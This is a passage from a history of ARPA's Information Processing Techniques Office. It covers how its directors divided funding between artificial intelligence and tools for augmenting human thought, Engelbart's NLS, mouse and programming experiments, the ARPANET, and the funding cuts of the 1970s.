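Because a single contract could cover several topics, Licklider divided each contract's cost among its topics, then added up what the office spent on each topic across all its contracts. An ordinary ledger would have put each contract in one category, and he recalled that the accountants had never seen anything like his method. Anyone who now wants to favour one kind of AI research over another would face the same problem of overlapping topics, and the totals would depend heavily on how they divided the cost of a shared computer.

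### A small part of ARPA and a large part of computing

According to the National Research Council, IPTO's budget was $15 million in 1965, far more than older sponsors such as the Office of Naval Research spent on computing. The National Science Foundation, which supports civilian research, opened a single office for computing in 1967 with a budget of $12.8 million. Of that, $11.3 million went to institutional support, mainly for university computing services, which left $1.5 million for everything else. The years and budget categories differ, but IPTO probably had several times as much money for computing research as the foundation did.

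The office was a minor part of ARPA. For fiscal 1964 the agency requested $128 million for missile defence and $13 million for command and control and computing. Ruina also spent more of his time on missile defence. Licklider said that Ruina listened long enough to understand the plan and then wanted only an occasional report, which Licklider called "a kind of benign neglect".

More ARPA money did not always increase total funding for computing. Licklider thought officials could use IPTO's budget as a reason to refuse the Office of Naval Research an increase for computing. But the naval office also helped ARPA spend its money, so it had some influence over more research than it could have funded itself. It had also been willing to fund AI when most other military research offices feared they could not defend it.

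### Who could say no

A programme manager at IPTO with an idea needed approval only from the office's director and the director of ARPA. Robert Taylor, who later ran the office, called this short chain of command "the joy of ARPA". Once both had approved, ARPA issued an order, and a military research office turned it into a contract and collected the progress reports. Licklider remembered getting one contract from idea to signature in two weeks.

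The office did not use peer review, in which outside scientists judge a proposal. Licklider asked many people where the best computing groups were, visited them, and tried to get contracts started. This was his own choice as much as ARPA's custom. In the same years, the agency chose twelve universities for its materials research laboratories through two rounds of competition that drew 76 proposals.

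Licklider was also close to the people he chose. He refused to deal with BBN himself because he had worked there, and its co-founder Leo Beranek came to ARPA to complain. But he also had friends at MIT. When a good researcher elsewhere could not write an acceptable proposal, Licklider sometimes practically wrote it for him, which meant he was no longer an independent judge of the result.

The grants were large, lasted several years and usually went to teams. Taylor thought individuals could find money elsewhere, and he could not remember the office ever funding one person's work. He wanted tenfold improvements and left smaller ones to the armed services and their contractors. Unlike the National Science Foundation, IPTO did not have to spread its money around the country, so it could concentrate on a few places. Doctoral students at those places could count on support until they finished.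 Because they lost this funding when they left, they often could not continue the same research elsewhere, and many took what they had learned into industry.

According to Licklider, a Pentagon official who wanted the money spent on something else got a younger colleague to write a letter saying that IPTO's research had no real value. The younger man did not want to do it and came to warn Licklider. They agreed to forget about the letter, and Licklider heard no more of it. Licklider is the only source for this story, but it suggests that a director could decide how to spend the office's budget with little outside check.

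Directors even largely chose their own successors. Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland in 1964, Taylor followed in 1966, and Lawrence Roberts in 1969. This kept people who understood the research in charge, but it also meant that the main way to change the office's direction was to persuade the director or wait for a new one.

### Sutherland and Taylor

Sutherland was a second lieutenant in the Army when Licklider picked him. ARPA's leaders worried that someone so young would struggle in the Pentagon, and they had to make sure that a colonel would not report to him. Licklider had few other candidates, because most of his colleagues would rather spend government money in their own laboratories than hand it out in Washington.

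As a student, Sutherland had written Sketchpad, a program that let a person draw on the TX-2's screen with a light pen. It was one of the best examples of what Licklider wanted. Yet in February 1965, as director of IPTO, Sutherland told a conference in Los Angeles that such systems might have no lasting purpose. People were talking about a laboratory where a mathematician could prove theorems with a computer's help, and he asked, "How about having the computer prove the theorems all by itself?" If AI researchers built such a machine, the system for helping mathematicians would be "useless". He predicted that in the distant future interest would move from people and computers working together to computers that sensed and acted on the world directly, including the people in it.

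Licklider had conceded much the same about the distant future, but he based his case on the years before it arrived. Sutherland was asking what the tools would be worth after that. His example supports his case well, because a proof is equally valid whoever finds it. It is less persuasive for decisions that a person has to answer for, such as a commander's.

He kept funding interactive computing despite the prediction. His main addition to the office's programme was computer graphics, and he funded Roberts at Lincoln Laboratory to work on displays that would run on time-shared computers. He also paid for experimental hardware, including the ILLIAC IV, a machine designed to carry out many calculations at once, and Clark's work on building computers from modules.

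ARPA's funding for AI grew at the same time. IPTO increased Stanford's funding in 1965, which allowed McCarthy's laboratory to buy better computers and start five large team projects. In 1966 a new AI centre opened at the Stanford Research Institute and set out to build machines that could gather information in hostile places without people present. ARPA was now funding both augmentation and autonomous robots at the same institute.

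Taylor had done research on hearing, like Licklider, and had managed research grants at NASA. He said he had become "heartily subscribed to the Licklider vision of interactive computing". By the time he took over, manufacturers were selling their own time-sharing systems, some simpler than the ones IPTO had paid for, and critics were asking whether small computers would be better. In 1967 Taylor still defended time-sharing as a way to give each user more storage and power than he could afford alone, but he increasingly valued it because it created communities of people who worked through the same machine.

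Taylor wanted to connect those communities. According to Living Internet's *IPTO*, he had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different research site, and saw that he could not keep adding one for every new site. In 1966 Charles Herzfeld, ARPA's director, promised him $1 million for a network. Taylor wanted Roberts to run it, but Roberts preferred graphics and refused. Taylor then asked Herzfeld to have the director of Lincoln Laboratory pressure Roberts, who came to Washington that December. Taylor approved the plan for the network, the ARPANET, in June 1968, eighteen days after Roberts submitted it.

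Norberg (1997) says in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* that the official purpose of ARPA's computer network was to let researchers share computers and avoid duplicating one another's work. IPTO's staff designed the network themselves, whereas Licklider had usually left such decisions to the laboratories. Taylor, too, continued to fund AI at MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute.

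### Why the money went where it did

Military need better explains why IPTO had a budget than how the office spent it. The Pentagon wanted better command and control, and the surplus Q-32 gave ARPA a reason to start. But a director who cared mostly about commanders would probably have put good displays ahead of time-sharing, and Licklider said afterwards that his programme "really wasn't a command and control research program". The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes IPTO's broad view of military usefulness in the 1960s, based on the principle that "what's good for the nation will be good for DARPA". Congress first insisted on a closer connection to military needs in the Mansfield Amendment of 1969.

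Forecasts had some influence on the order of priorities, but they do not explain the division of money very well. Licklider thought that partnership between people and computers should come before automation, and at MIT in 1961 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had called that partnership the main research task at that stage of computing. Sutherland doubted that the partnership would last and Taylor was enthusiastic about it, yet both men funded interaction as well as AI.

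Personal conviction mattered most for time-sharing and the network. Licklider had added time-sharing to the office's programme himself, and no military service was asking for a network of thinking centers. He wanted both, he controlled the money, and almost nobody could stop him. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office* says the office's investment strategy followed his vision. That is broadly true of Taylor, though Sutherland rejected part of the vision and Taylor had to press Roberts into building the network. If the coin toss had sent Frick to Washington instead of Licklider, IPTO might have put its early money into something else.

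The supply of researchers best explains why AI received money under all three directors. Licklider had given the Air Force the same reason in 1961, and it became more pressing once he had a budget. He had expected to stay one year and stayed two, which was too short to start a field from nothing. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had to fund work already under way so that he would have something to demonstrate. MIT and Carnegie already had strong groups, and a third formed around McCarthy when he moved to Stanford.

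Licklider also ran ARPA's behavioural science programme, which had a budget of about $2 million, and he wanted to build centres for research on human performance at Michigan and Ohio State. He had money and conviction, as he had in computing, and he knew psychology better than computing, but the centres never formed. He concluded that leading social scientists wanted to work alone or run their own groups and would not work for one another.

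The same people often worked on both AI and augmentation. Licklider thought McCarthy was probably the source of most of the early enthusiasm for time-sharing and had pushed BBN into building its first time-sharing system. If IPTO had refused to fund anyone whose main goal was artificial intelligence, it would have turned McCarthy away.

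## What the augmentation money produced, 1963 to 1972

Engelbart spent his first year of ARPA funding trying to use the Q-32 computer remotely, and had little to show for it. Remote access suited bootstrapping badly because researchers who used each tool to build the next needed a computer that responded immediately.

NASA, where Taylor was still managing research grants, paid for much of the recovery. Under a NASA contract, Engelbart, English and Huddart studied how a person could control text on a screen (*Computer-Aided Display Control*, 1965). A 1967 report from the laboratory, *Study For The Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, calls these techniques the "operational foundation" of the system that followed. The Air Force paid for a project on managing programmers' design documents. ARPA was providing most of the laboratory's money by the late 1960s, but it shares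 the credit for the results with NASA and the Air Force.

### How NLS worked

The system was NLS, the oN-Line System, and the staff of Engelbart's laboratory, ARC, used it to write, edit, program and keep their records.

An NLS document was an outline made of short statements, each numbered by its place in the hierarchy. Statement 3b4 was the fourth item under 3b, which was the second item under 3. If the writer moved a statement, NLS renumbered the rest. A reader could display only the top one or two levels, or only the first line of each statement, to see the plan of a long report on one screen before opening the part they needed. A statement could also link to a statement in another document, and the reader followed the link by pointing at it.

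People pointed with the mouse, a small box with two wheels underneath, set at right angles. One wheel turned when the box moved sideways and the other when it moved forwards or back. Each wheel changed a voltage, and the computer converted the two voltages into the position of a spot on the screen. The left hand rested on a keyset, five keys that the user pressed in combinations like chords on a piano. The 31 possible combinations (2⁵ − 1) were enough for the alphabet. A photograph in English (1969), *Study For The Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques*, shows William English, the engineer who built the mouse, working with both hands. To delete a word, he would enter the command with his left hand, point to the word with his right and press a button on the mouse. Once he had learned the chords, he could do this without reaching for the ordinary keyboard.

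On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to more than 1,000 computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. According to DARPA, the computer was 30 miles away in Menlo Park, and the audience watched on a screen 22 feet high. Engelbart spent ninety minutes editing documents, following links and rearranging lists. Colleagues in Menlo Park joined him on a shared screen, with a video inset showing the person at the other end. Charles Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, recalled that people were "spellbound".

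The computer was an SDS 940, which had come out of ARPA's time-sharing programme. Researchers at Berkeley had adapted an earlier machine so that several people could use it at once, and the manufacturer sold the result. Engelbart got his SDS 940 five years after losing his first year to time-sharing.

The demonstration was strong evidence that the system worked, at least for the people who had built it and practised on it every day. But according to the Computer History Museum, a steep learning curve and arcane functions put off many of the people who later tried NLS over a network.

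### The Journal

Although NLS had shared screens, Engelbart's student David Evans complained in his dissertation that it was only a "highly developed monologue support system". According to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), he thought it served one person well but did not support collaboration, least of all among people scattered across the country.

Engelbart and Evans intended the Journal to fix this. When somebody submitted a message or document, NLS gave it a number, stored a permanent copy that nobody could alter, and notified the people it was for. Anyone in the laboratory could find it by number, author or keyword, and link a reply to it. The staff were using the Journal regularly by 1970–71, and it collected more than 30,000 entries in five years, or about 23 every working day. The laboratory had about 30 people in 1969 and 50 at its peak.

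The Journal, which nobody outside ARC used, came close to the linked record of reasoning that Engelbart had imagined for his architect in 1962. A newcomer could trace how the group had reached a decision and who had objected. Bardini and Friedewald judge that it worked well for spreading news quickly and discussing half-formed ideas. They are less sure that it ever helped with planning, the use its creators had intended.

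### The test of the mouse

NLS users had to point at the screen all day, so the laboratory tested different pointing devices. It tried a lever moved with the knee and a pointer controlled by the nose, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *MouseSite Archive*. English, Engelbart and Melvyn Berman published the main comparison in 1967. They timed how long people took to move a hand to the device, bring the cursor to a target on the screen and select it, and they counted errors. The devices included the mouse, a light pen, a tablet called the Grafacon and two kinds of joystick, one that controlled the cursor's position and one that controlled its speed.

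The mouse was the fastest, but Card, English and Burr (1978) pointed out that the paper gave average times without saying how much they varied, so a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two devices was luck. They also noted that the experimenters had not studied how the distance to the target affected the result. In their own, more careful experiment, the mouse was faster than a joystick and two sets of keys, and people made fewer errors with it. English took part in both studies, so the second was not fully independent, but the mouse's later success makes the result easy to believe.

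The 1967 experimenters concluded that raw speed mattered less than how easily the hand could reach the device, what else that hand had to do, and how tiring the posture was. This was sensible advice for designing a workstation, but it was far from Engelbart's aim of helping people solve complex problems, since selecting a word on the screen is a small part of deciding what to write.

### Interactive against batch programming

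ARPA also paid to test a more basic assumption, that people work better when the computer responds at once. Sackman, Erikson and Grant ran two experiments on the Q-32 at SDC, which they believed were the first controlled measurements of programmers' performance. They reported the experiments in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (1966), and a leading computing journal published the work in 1968.

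In the first experiment, twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to solve algebraic equations that a user typed in and one to find the only path through a 400-cell maze. They wrote their code away from the computer, and the experimenters timed how long they took to debug it. Each programmer debugged one program interactively. For the other, he handed a written request to a member of staff and got the results two hours later, which was quicker than most real batch systems. Half of the programmers debugged the algebra program interactively and the other half debugged the maze program interactively, so neither method had the easier task.

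In the second experiment, nine trainees worked on two simpler problems, a sorting program and a puzzle with four cubes. Instead of a fixed delay, trainees in the non-interactive condition had to leave the system after every attempt to run the program. They usually waited only minutes to get back on.

| Program | Hours of debugging, interactive | Hours of debugging, non-interactive | Seconds of computer time, interactive | Seconds of computer time, non-interactive |
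| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra (experienced) | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
| Maze (experienced) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Sorting (trainees) | 0.71 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 109.1 |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290.2 | 875.3 |

Interactive debugging took fewer hours on average for all four programs, but the statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest because individuals differed so much. The experienced programmers' raw hours did not differ significantly between the two methods. Sackman and colleagues found a significant difference, at the 2.5 per cent level, only after transforming the figures to reduce the influence of extreme values and adjusting for each person's coding speed. The trainees' raw hours reached only the 13 per cent level, which most researchers would not accept as significant.

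The experienced programmers' hours also included the time they spent waiting. The batch method took 15.7 hours longer on the algebra program, or about eight two-hour waits, and 8.3 hours longer on the maze, or about four. Waiting could therefore account for the whole difference, and a programmer with other work to do meanwhile would have lost much less time. The trainees' results are better evidence that interaction itself helps, because the non-interactive method added more time to their work than they spent waiting. Sackman and colleagues suggested that a programmer who can work without a break does not have to remember the problem all over again.

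Managers in the 1960s also cared about the cost of the computer. On the algebra program, the interactive programmers used an average of 359 more seconds of computer time and saved 15.7 hours of their own time, about 2.6 hours for each extra minute of computer time. This apparent saving leaves out the extra equipment and software that time-sharing needed, and the difference in computer time was not statistically significant. Lampson (1967) complained that the first account of the experiment did not discuss what its numbers meant, and that the figures for computer time depended heavily on the quirks of the system.

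### Differences between programmers

Sackman and colleagues thought their most important practical finding was how much individual programmers differed. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Managers and textbook writers repeated this figure for decades as proof that the best programmers are 28 times as good as the worst.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the original data and found that the 28:1 ratio mixed people who had worked interactively with people who had waited for batch results. Among people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio was about 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had also written in the computer's low-level language instead of the recommended one, and without them the ratio fell to 9.5 to 1. The ratio between the best and worst person is a poor measure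 anyway, because it tends to grow with the number of people tested. Prechelt collected data on 61 tasks from software experiments and found that a typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as a typical member of the faster half.

Even a two-to-one ratio was much larger than the usual difference between two experimental methods. A research manager might have gained as much by choosing good people as by buying them better tools, but neither the trainees' class grades nor a standard programming test predicted who would do well in the experiment.

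Licklider committed ARPA's money to time-sharing in 1963, three years before the SDC results. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) describes a much larger comparison, in which 415 Air Force cadets worked on twelve standard problems. By then most of IPTO's laboratories had worked interactively for years.

### What nobody measured

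NLS was built to make groups better at hard problems, but nobody tested whether it did. Engelbart had planned to find out. In June 1961 he divided his programme into four efforts, one of which was to develop ways of measuring the human activity he wanted to improve. He also imagined a laboratory where test subjects would work in a carefully controlled setting. Instead, his group used its tools all day and judged them by that experience.

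Everyday use reveals a tool's faults, but it is a poor way to measure how much the tool helps, because the users judging it have spent years learning it and want it to succeed, and nobody knows how well they would have done with paper and a telephone. A proper comparison would have given similar groups the same problem, some with NLS and some without, after enough training to make the system familiar. The judges would not have known which group produced which answer.

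The differences between individuals would have made a small improvement hard to detect. In Prechelt's data, the standard deviation of working times was typically about half the average. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction in working time would therefore have required about 98 people with NLS and 98 without it (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5/0.2)²). To detect a halving of the time, 16 in each condition would have been enough. Engelbart hoped for more, since the fictional Joe in his 1962 report put the gain for a team of three at about tenfold. Testing teams would have taken more people, because each team counts as one result. But if the gains were as large as he hoped, ARPA could have confirmed them for a small fraction of what it was spending on computers.

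This gap limits what anyone can conclude from NLS about augmentation. The designers of NLS showed that people could write, link and discuss documents through a computer years before most of the computing profession thought of doing so, but no one knows how much better its users thought as a result.

### Time-sharing and graphics

IPTO spent far more on general equipment than on NLS, and the equipment spread further. Time-sharing moved from laboratories into ordinary commercial use. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) traces the time-shared minicomputers that dominated the market in the 1970s and early 1980s to Project MAC and to earlier work at MIT that the National Science Foundation had funded.

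ARPA paid for several graphics systems that let people work with drawings on a computer. In 1964 the RAND Corporation built a tablet, about ten inches square, that sensed the position of a stylus using a grid of 100 lines to the inch. A history on the website of Shapr3D, a design-software company, says it was one of the first devices that let people point without touching the screen. *An Integrated Hardware-Software System for Computer Graphics in Time-Sharing* (Thornhill, Stotz and colleagues, 1968) describes a console at MIT, connected to Project MAC's shared computer, on which engineers could turn and inspect three-dimensional line drawings. ARPA also funded AMBIT/G, which researchers at Lincoln Laboratory wrote the same year. Its users could choose icons and menu items by pointing at them (Myers, 1998).

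Few people outside research used any of this at first, because the hardware cost too much. According to the National Research Council, delays like this are one reason the benefits of research are hard to measure, since an invention may have to wait decades for another technology to make it useful. The council also credits ARPA-funded work at Engelbart's institute with contributing to the graphical interfaces of 1990s personal computers.

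Engelbart's ideas spread unevenly. According to the Computer History Museum, the mouse, which he regarded as an accessory, became a household object, while the features he cared most about took decades to reach the public or never did. Most early personal computers stood alone, without shared documents. When the World Wide Web brought links to the public in the 1990s, most readers could follow them but could not edit the pages. One reason for the uneven spread was that NLS took far longer to learn than the web, which took minutes.

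### The ARPANET

The ARPANET carried its first message on 29 October 1969, from Leonard Kleinrock's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, to ARC. The programmers meant to send "login", but the computer crashed after two letters. By 1972 the network had 29 nodes, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*.

When Engelbart heard of the plan for the network in 1966, he later told historians, his first thought was "Why would anyone want to do that?" By April 1967 he had seen how it could bring NLS to people outside his laboratory, and he volunteered to run the Network Information Center, which would keep the records that the network's users needed. His staff were not pleased. When he asked the other laboratories what they wanted from the centre, some said there was little need for it and others wanted it to lead the development of the whole network. Most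 came to treat it as a library and did not adopt NLS for working together.

ARPANET users adopted electronic mail. Simple mail programs ran on many kinds of computer and soon became the most popular use of the network, which ARPA had justified mainly as a way to share expensive machines. ARC's mail system did more, but it assumed that everyone was using NLS on the same computer. The ARPANET thus let people communicate by computer, as Licklider and Taylor had envisioned, but without much of Engelbart's method for organising what they said.

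### What AI and interactive computing gave each other

AI researchers, especially McCarthy, had helped invent the time-sharing that augmentation needed. Later AI research was also used in tools that people direct. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the likely structure of organic molecules, led to advisory systems for engineers and doctors. AI research also contributed to grammar checkers and fault-diagnosis software. Licklider had mentioned five years for the speech recogniser on his 1960 list, but the National Research Council dates reliable continuous speech recognition on personal computers to the 1990s.

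Interactive computing also benefited AI research. AI researchers spent much of their time debugging programs whose behaviour they could not predict, the kind of work that interactive computing helps most. If the SDC averages are roughly right, experienced programmers took between a third and two-thirds as long to debug a program interactively as they did with a two-hour wait for results.

The PDP-10 computer shows how closely the two lines of work depended on each other. AI laboratories favoured it for LISP, the programming language McCarthy had invented for AI. BBN wrote a time-sharing system for it, TENEX, partly because its own AI researchers needed more memory for large LISP programs. ARC then moved NLS to a PDP-10 running TENEX, partly because so many other laboratories had the same machine. In April 1971, nine of the 25 computers on the ARPANET were PDP-10s. Software written for one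 laboratory's PDP-10 could often run on another's, and the network let researchers use distant machines.

Students also moved between the fields. American universities had 6 departments of computer science or engineering in 1965 and 56 in 1975, and federal money paid for much of the graduate training. A student who learned to program on a time-sharing system could later build either tools for people or programs that acted alone, and funders could not decide which.

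These spillovers were largest for the most general products. Faster programming and shared computers helped everyone who wrote software, including people trying to replace human judgement. Structured documents and the Journal were more specific to Engelbart's purpose of helping groups record and discuss their reasoning. A funder who wanted to advance augmentation without advancing AI would probably have done better to fund NLS than time-sharing. But NLS may have had little effect on AI only because so few people outside ARC used it.

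### What would have happened without ARPA

By 1965 most computer manufacturers had announced time-sharing systems, which is good evidence that time-sharing would have arrived without ARPA. Researchers at MIT had demonstrated a system in November 1961, almost a year before Licklider took charge of the money. BBN also had a system, and Dartmouth College built one for its students with support from the National Science Foundation.

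ARPA influenced the manufacturers, however. In 1964 Project MAC chose a General Electric computer over one from IBM, and losing such a prominent customer helped push IBM to announce a time-sharing machine the following year. The industry also relied on support from the wider government, with federal contracts still funding about 35 per cent of IBM's research and development in 1963, according to the National Research Council. Without IPTO, time-sharing would probably have come a few years later and in simpler forms, with other agencies paying for some of the research. Large, ambitious systems such as Project MAC's would probably have been affected most.

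ARPA made more difference to the network, because it could ask laboratories that depended on its money to connect different kinds of computers, even though many were reluctant. A manufacturer would have had more reason to connect only its own machines. The network's early users also gave the Internet's standards a lead over rival ones, so a network that started later might have developed quite differently. The main technical idea, packet switching, did not depend on ARPA. Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently worked out how to divide messages into small blocks and send each separately, and his group also built a network.

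Linked documents would have appeared without NLS, because Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", had the idea independently and built some of it with Andries van Dam. But nobody else was trying to develop tools, training and working methods together for a whole organisation. Engelbart might have continued on NASA and Air Force money alone, but with a much smaller staff and probably without a demonstration on the scale of the one in 1968.

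AI had fewer other sources of funding than time-sharing did. IBM and AT&T both started small AI programmes in the 1950s and cut them back when they saw that basic research might produce nothing to sell for more than a decade. Federal agencies, chiefly ARPA, then provided most of the money. If manufacturers were ready to build time-sharing systems but unwilling to wait for AI, each dollar from IPTO probably changed the course of AI more than that of time-sharing, even though Licklider had given time-sharing priority.

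## Why support for augmentation ended, 1969 to 1977

ARPA stopped funding Engelbart's laboratory in about 1974 but kept paying for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon (formerly the Carnegie Institute of Technology). The agency seems to have backed both AI and machines that help people think, then dropped the latter when money got tight.

Licklider, the best-known advocate of augmentation, returned to run IPTO in January 1974, so he was probably in charge when ARC lost its money. ARPA also ended its speech-recognition programme and moved money out of robotics in the mid-1970s. The agency had become less patient with long-term computing research of every kind. ARC suffered more than the AI laboratories mainly because few people outside ARC wanted its system and some of the engineers who had built it had already left.

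### The Mansfield Amendment

By 1969 the Vietnam War had made many Americans uneasy about how much university science the military paid for. That August, during the Senate's debate on defence spending, J. William Fulbright proposed a limit on the research the military could fund. It became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, its most vocal defender. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969) enacted the limit, letting the Defense Department pay for a research project only if the project had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

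The Pentagon did not tell its officials how to decide which research qualified, so each service worked out its own test. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the results. According to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*, the armed services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Only 220 of these were due to receive money that year, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the research budget. The Navy dropped a study of tooth decay it had supported for 14 years, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter.

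The amendment did not force ARPA to give up augmentation, and the agency did not disqualify any of its projects. Its director, Eberhardt Rechtin, told Congress that he and his deputy had reviewed them all in 1967 and 1968 and had already pushed them towards military uses. GAO thought ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the services had, and questioned several of its behavioural science projects. For one of these, ARPA planned to spend $9.6 million on computer tools at two universities. Behavioural scientists would use the tools to call up data from many sources, organise it, run statistics and test models. This was close to what Licklider had wanted for scientists in 1957, and ARPA judged it relevant to defence.

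The strict wording applied for only one year. In May 1970 the House of Representatives voted to drop it, and Congress settled on a milder test that required research to have only a "potential" relationship to a military function. Congress later replaced that wording too, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020).

Officials were sometimes more cautious than the law required. *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (Physics Today, 1970) reports that the Pentagon used the strict test to stop some projects funded with money from earlier years, which the law did not cover. Rechtin ordered his staff to explain in writing the military relevance of every new or extended project. Telepolis argues that the amendment went on harming basic research after Congress had softened it. This is plausible, because officials who must defend each project in writing have a reason to avoid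 those that are hard to defend. But ARPA's budget also fell from nearly $300 million in the mid-1960s to little more than $200 million in the early 1970s, before adjusting for inflation, so its managers would have had to be more selective anyway.

### A budget line for AI

Until 1969, much of ARPA's AI money came through larger contracts such as Project MAC, which had few specific objectives for AI. When Roberts became director of IPTO that year, he created a formal AI programme with its own budget line and subprogrammes. He had to justify that line to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress.

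According to the National Research Council, ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers began to feel constrained. Some members of Congress were already asking why the military was paying people to program computers to play chess and checkers.

A separate budget line lets a funder favour a field deliberately, but critics can also see exactly what to cut. AI funding had been safer when AI shared a contract with time-sharing, because anyone who wanted to cut it first had to work out which part of the contract covered AI.

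### Speech Understanding Research

Roberts's most ambitious AI project was Speech Understanding Research, which he started in 1971 to build a computer that could follow continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had ten years earlier called partnership between people and computers the main research task of the day. According to Roberts, Pierce said making a computer understand speech was impossible.

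Roberts wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, proposed an easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned another five after that. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, BBN, Lincoln Laboratory, SDC and the Stanford Research Institute.

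At the end of the five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But ARPA and the researchers had not agreed at the start exactly how to test the systems, and they argued over what the results meant. Nobody tested the system that SDC and the Stanford Research Institute had built together. Some researchers, and some of ARPA's own managers, concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

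The research turned out to be valuable. James and Janet Baker, who worked on the project as graduate students, recognised speech by calculating which sequences of sounds and words were most probable, without giving the computer any rules of English. They later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. When the agency returned to speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to measure success.

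The end of the speech programme set back augmentation as well as AI, because Licklider had listed speech recognition in 1960 as one of the prerequisites for symbiosis.

### The Lighthill report

AI researchers had also raised expectations they could not meet. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

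Three years later Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that its successes came from older disciplines, and he criticised robotics especially sharply. Grudin, a Microsoft researcher, writes in his history *AI and HCI* (2009) that AI funding in Britain all but vanished as a result.

In the United States, the Defense Department set up a panel, known as the American Study Group, to assess ARPA's AI programme. The panel included some of the leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. According to the National Research Council, the two reports led ARPA to move money from robotics to research with a military mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robotics, including a mobile robot named Shakey. Research on Shakey had produced lasting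 advances in planning and computer vision, but these did not protect the programme when ARPA's expectations changed.

People at the time disagreed about how much Lighthill's report mattered. The AI researcher Saul Amarel said that it "didn't affect this country". Roberts had been asking for more tangible results since 1969, so American officials were sceptical before the report appeared. It probably gave them a respectable argument for something they were already inclined to do.

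ARPA's cuts to robotics are strong evidence that it did not choose automation over augmentation. Shakey's designers, who worked at the same institute as Engelbart, wanted a machine that could act without a person present. Both groups lost ARPA funding within a few years of each other.

### Milestones

Roberts left ARPA in September 1973 for a company that sold network services, and Licklider came back to replace him. Licklider had much less freedom to start new projects than in 1962. Stephen Lukasik, now ARPA's director, wanted every proposal to include milestones, which were results promised by set dates. Licklider thought the ideas in a proposal from Stanford were great, but the researchers had to restructure it completely to add milestones. Les Earnest, the SAGE veteran who had reviewed the Bomarc missile, later objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

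George Heilmeier succeeded Lukasik in January 1975 and put more pressure on AI research. He did not introduce milestones, although people usually associate them with him. Licklider thought that Heilmeier, a physicist who had worked on liquid crystal displays, wanted to understand AI the way he understood a display. According to Telepolis, Heilmeier pressed Licklider to justify AI's relevance to defence. In April 1975 Licklider warned the researchers he funded that ARPA's leaders were devaluing basic research in favour of solving the Pentagon's immediate problems.

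Heilmeier also asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, to examine the whole field. Marvin Denicoff, who funded computing research at the Office of Naval Research, believed that Heilmeier wanted to eliminate AI but settled for "just one pound of flesh", the speech programme. Grudin dates the end of that programme to 1975, though its five years ran into 1976. Heilmeier probably decided in 1975 not to renew it and let the existing contracts finish. Denicoff supported the speech research, so he may have exaggerated the threat to the rest of AI. But he and Licklider independently described Heilmeier, the agency's director, as hostile to AI at first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency had just chosen AI over augmentation.

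Heilmeier also changed how ARPA ran IPTO. Earlier directors had chosen their own successors, but Heilmeier chose Licklider's, an Army colonel named David Russell. He also gave the office less freedom to develop its own programmes. Robert Kahn, who led IPTO from 1979, recalled that the office started a programme to build new centres of excellence in computer science but had to phase it out because ARPA preferred to fund specific ideas. Licklider had proposed research on management information, which was closer to augmentation than to AI, but could not get it approved.

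### A laboratory that was also a library

ARC's problems had begun before Licklider returned. Bardini and Friedewald could trace the laboratory's decline through the memos its staff kept in the Journal.

Engelbart had hoped that the Network Information Center would bring the ARPANET's users to NLS, but most wanted only a library. The centre went online in late 1971, and by January 1972 Richard Watson, who had recently joined the laboratory, reported that it had a bad reputation. At a meeting of the network's designers in Illinois, he found that "ARC and NIC were somewhat of a joke". People he knew kept asking why he had gone to work there.

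In October 1973 Watson wrote a longer memo explaining what had gone wrong. ARPA had given little or no guidance on what it wanted from the centre or how much it would pay. It had no procedure for telling the centre when a new site joined the network. Two or three other groups were offering similar services.

Watson also blamed the laboratory. Its managers, including himself, had valued the centre for what it could do for ARC's research. The staff had to use NLS to provide the service, so they often thought of the network's needs in terms of what NLS could do, and sometimes misunderstood what people wanted. NLS lacked some features an information service needed, and the researchers kept changing it. ARC was trying to use one system to serve both people who wanted it to work the same way every day and researchers who needed to be free to take it apart.

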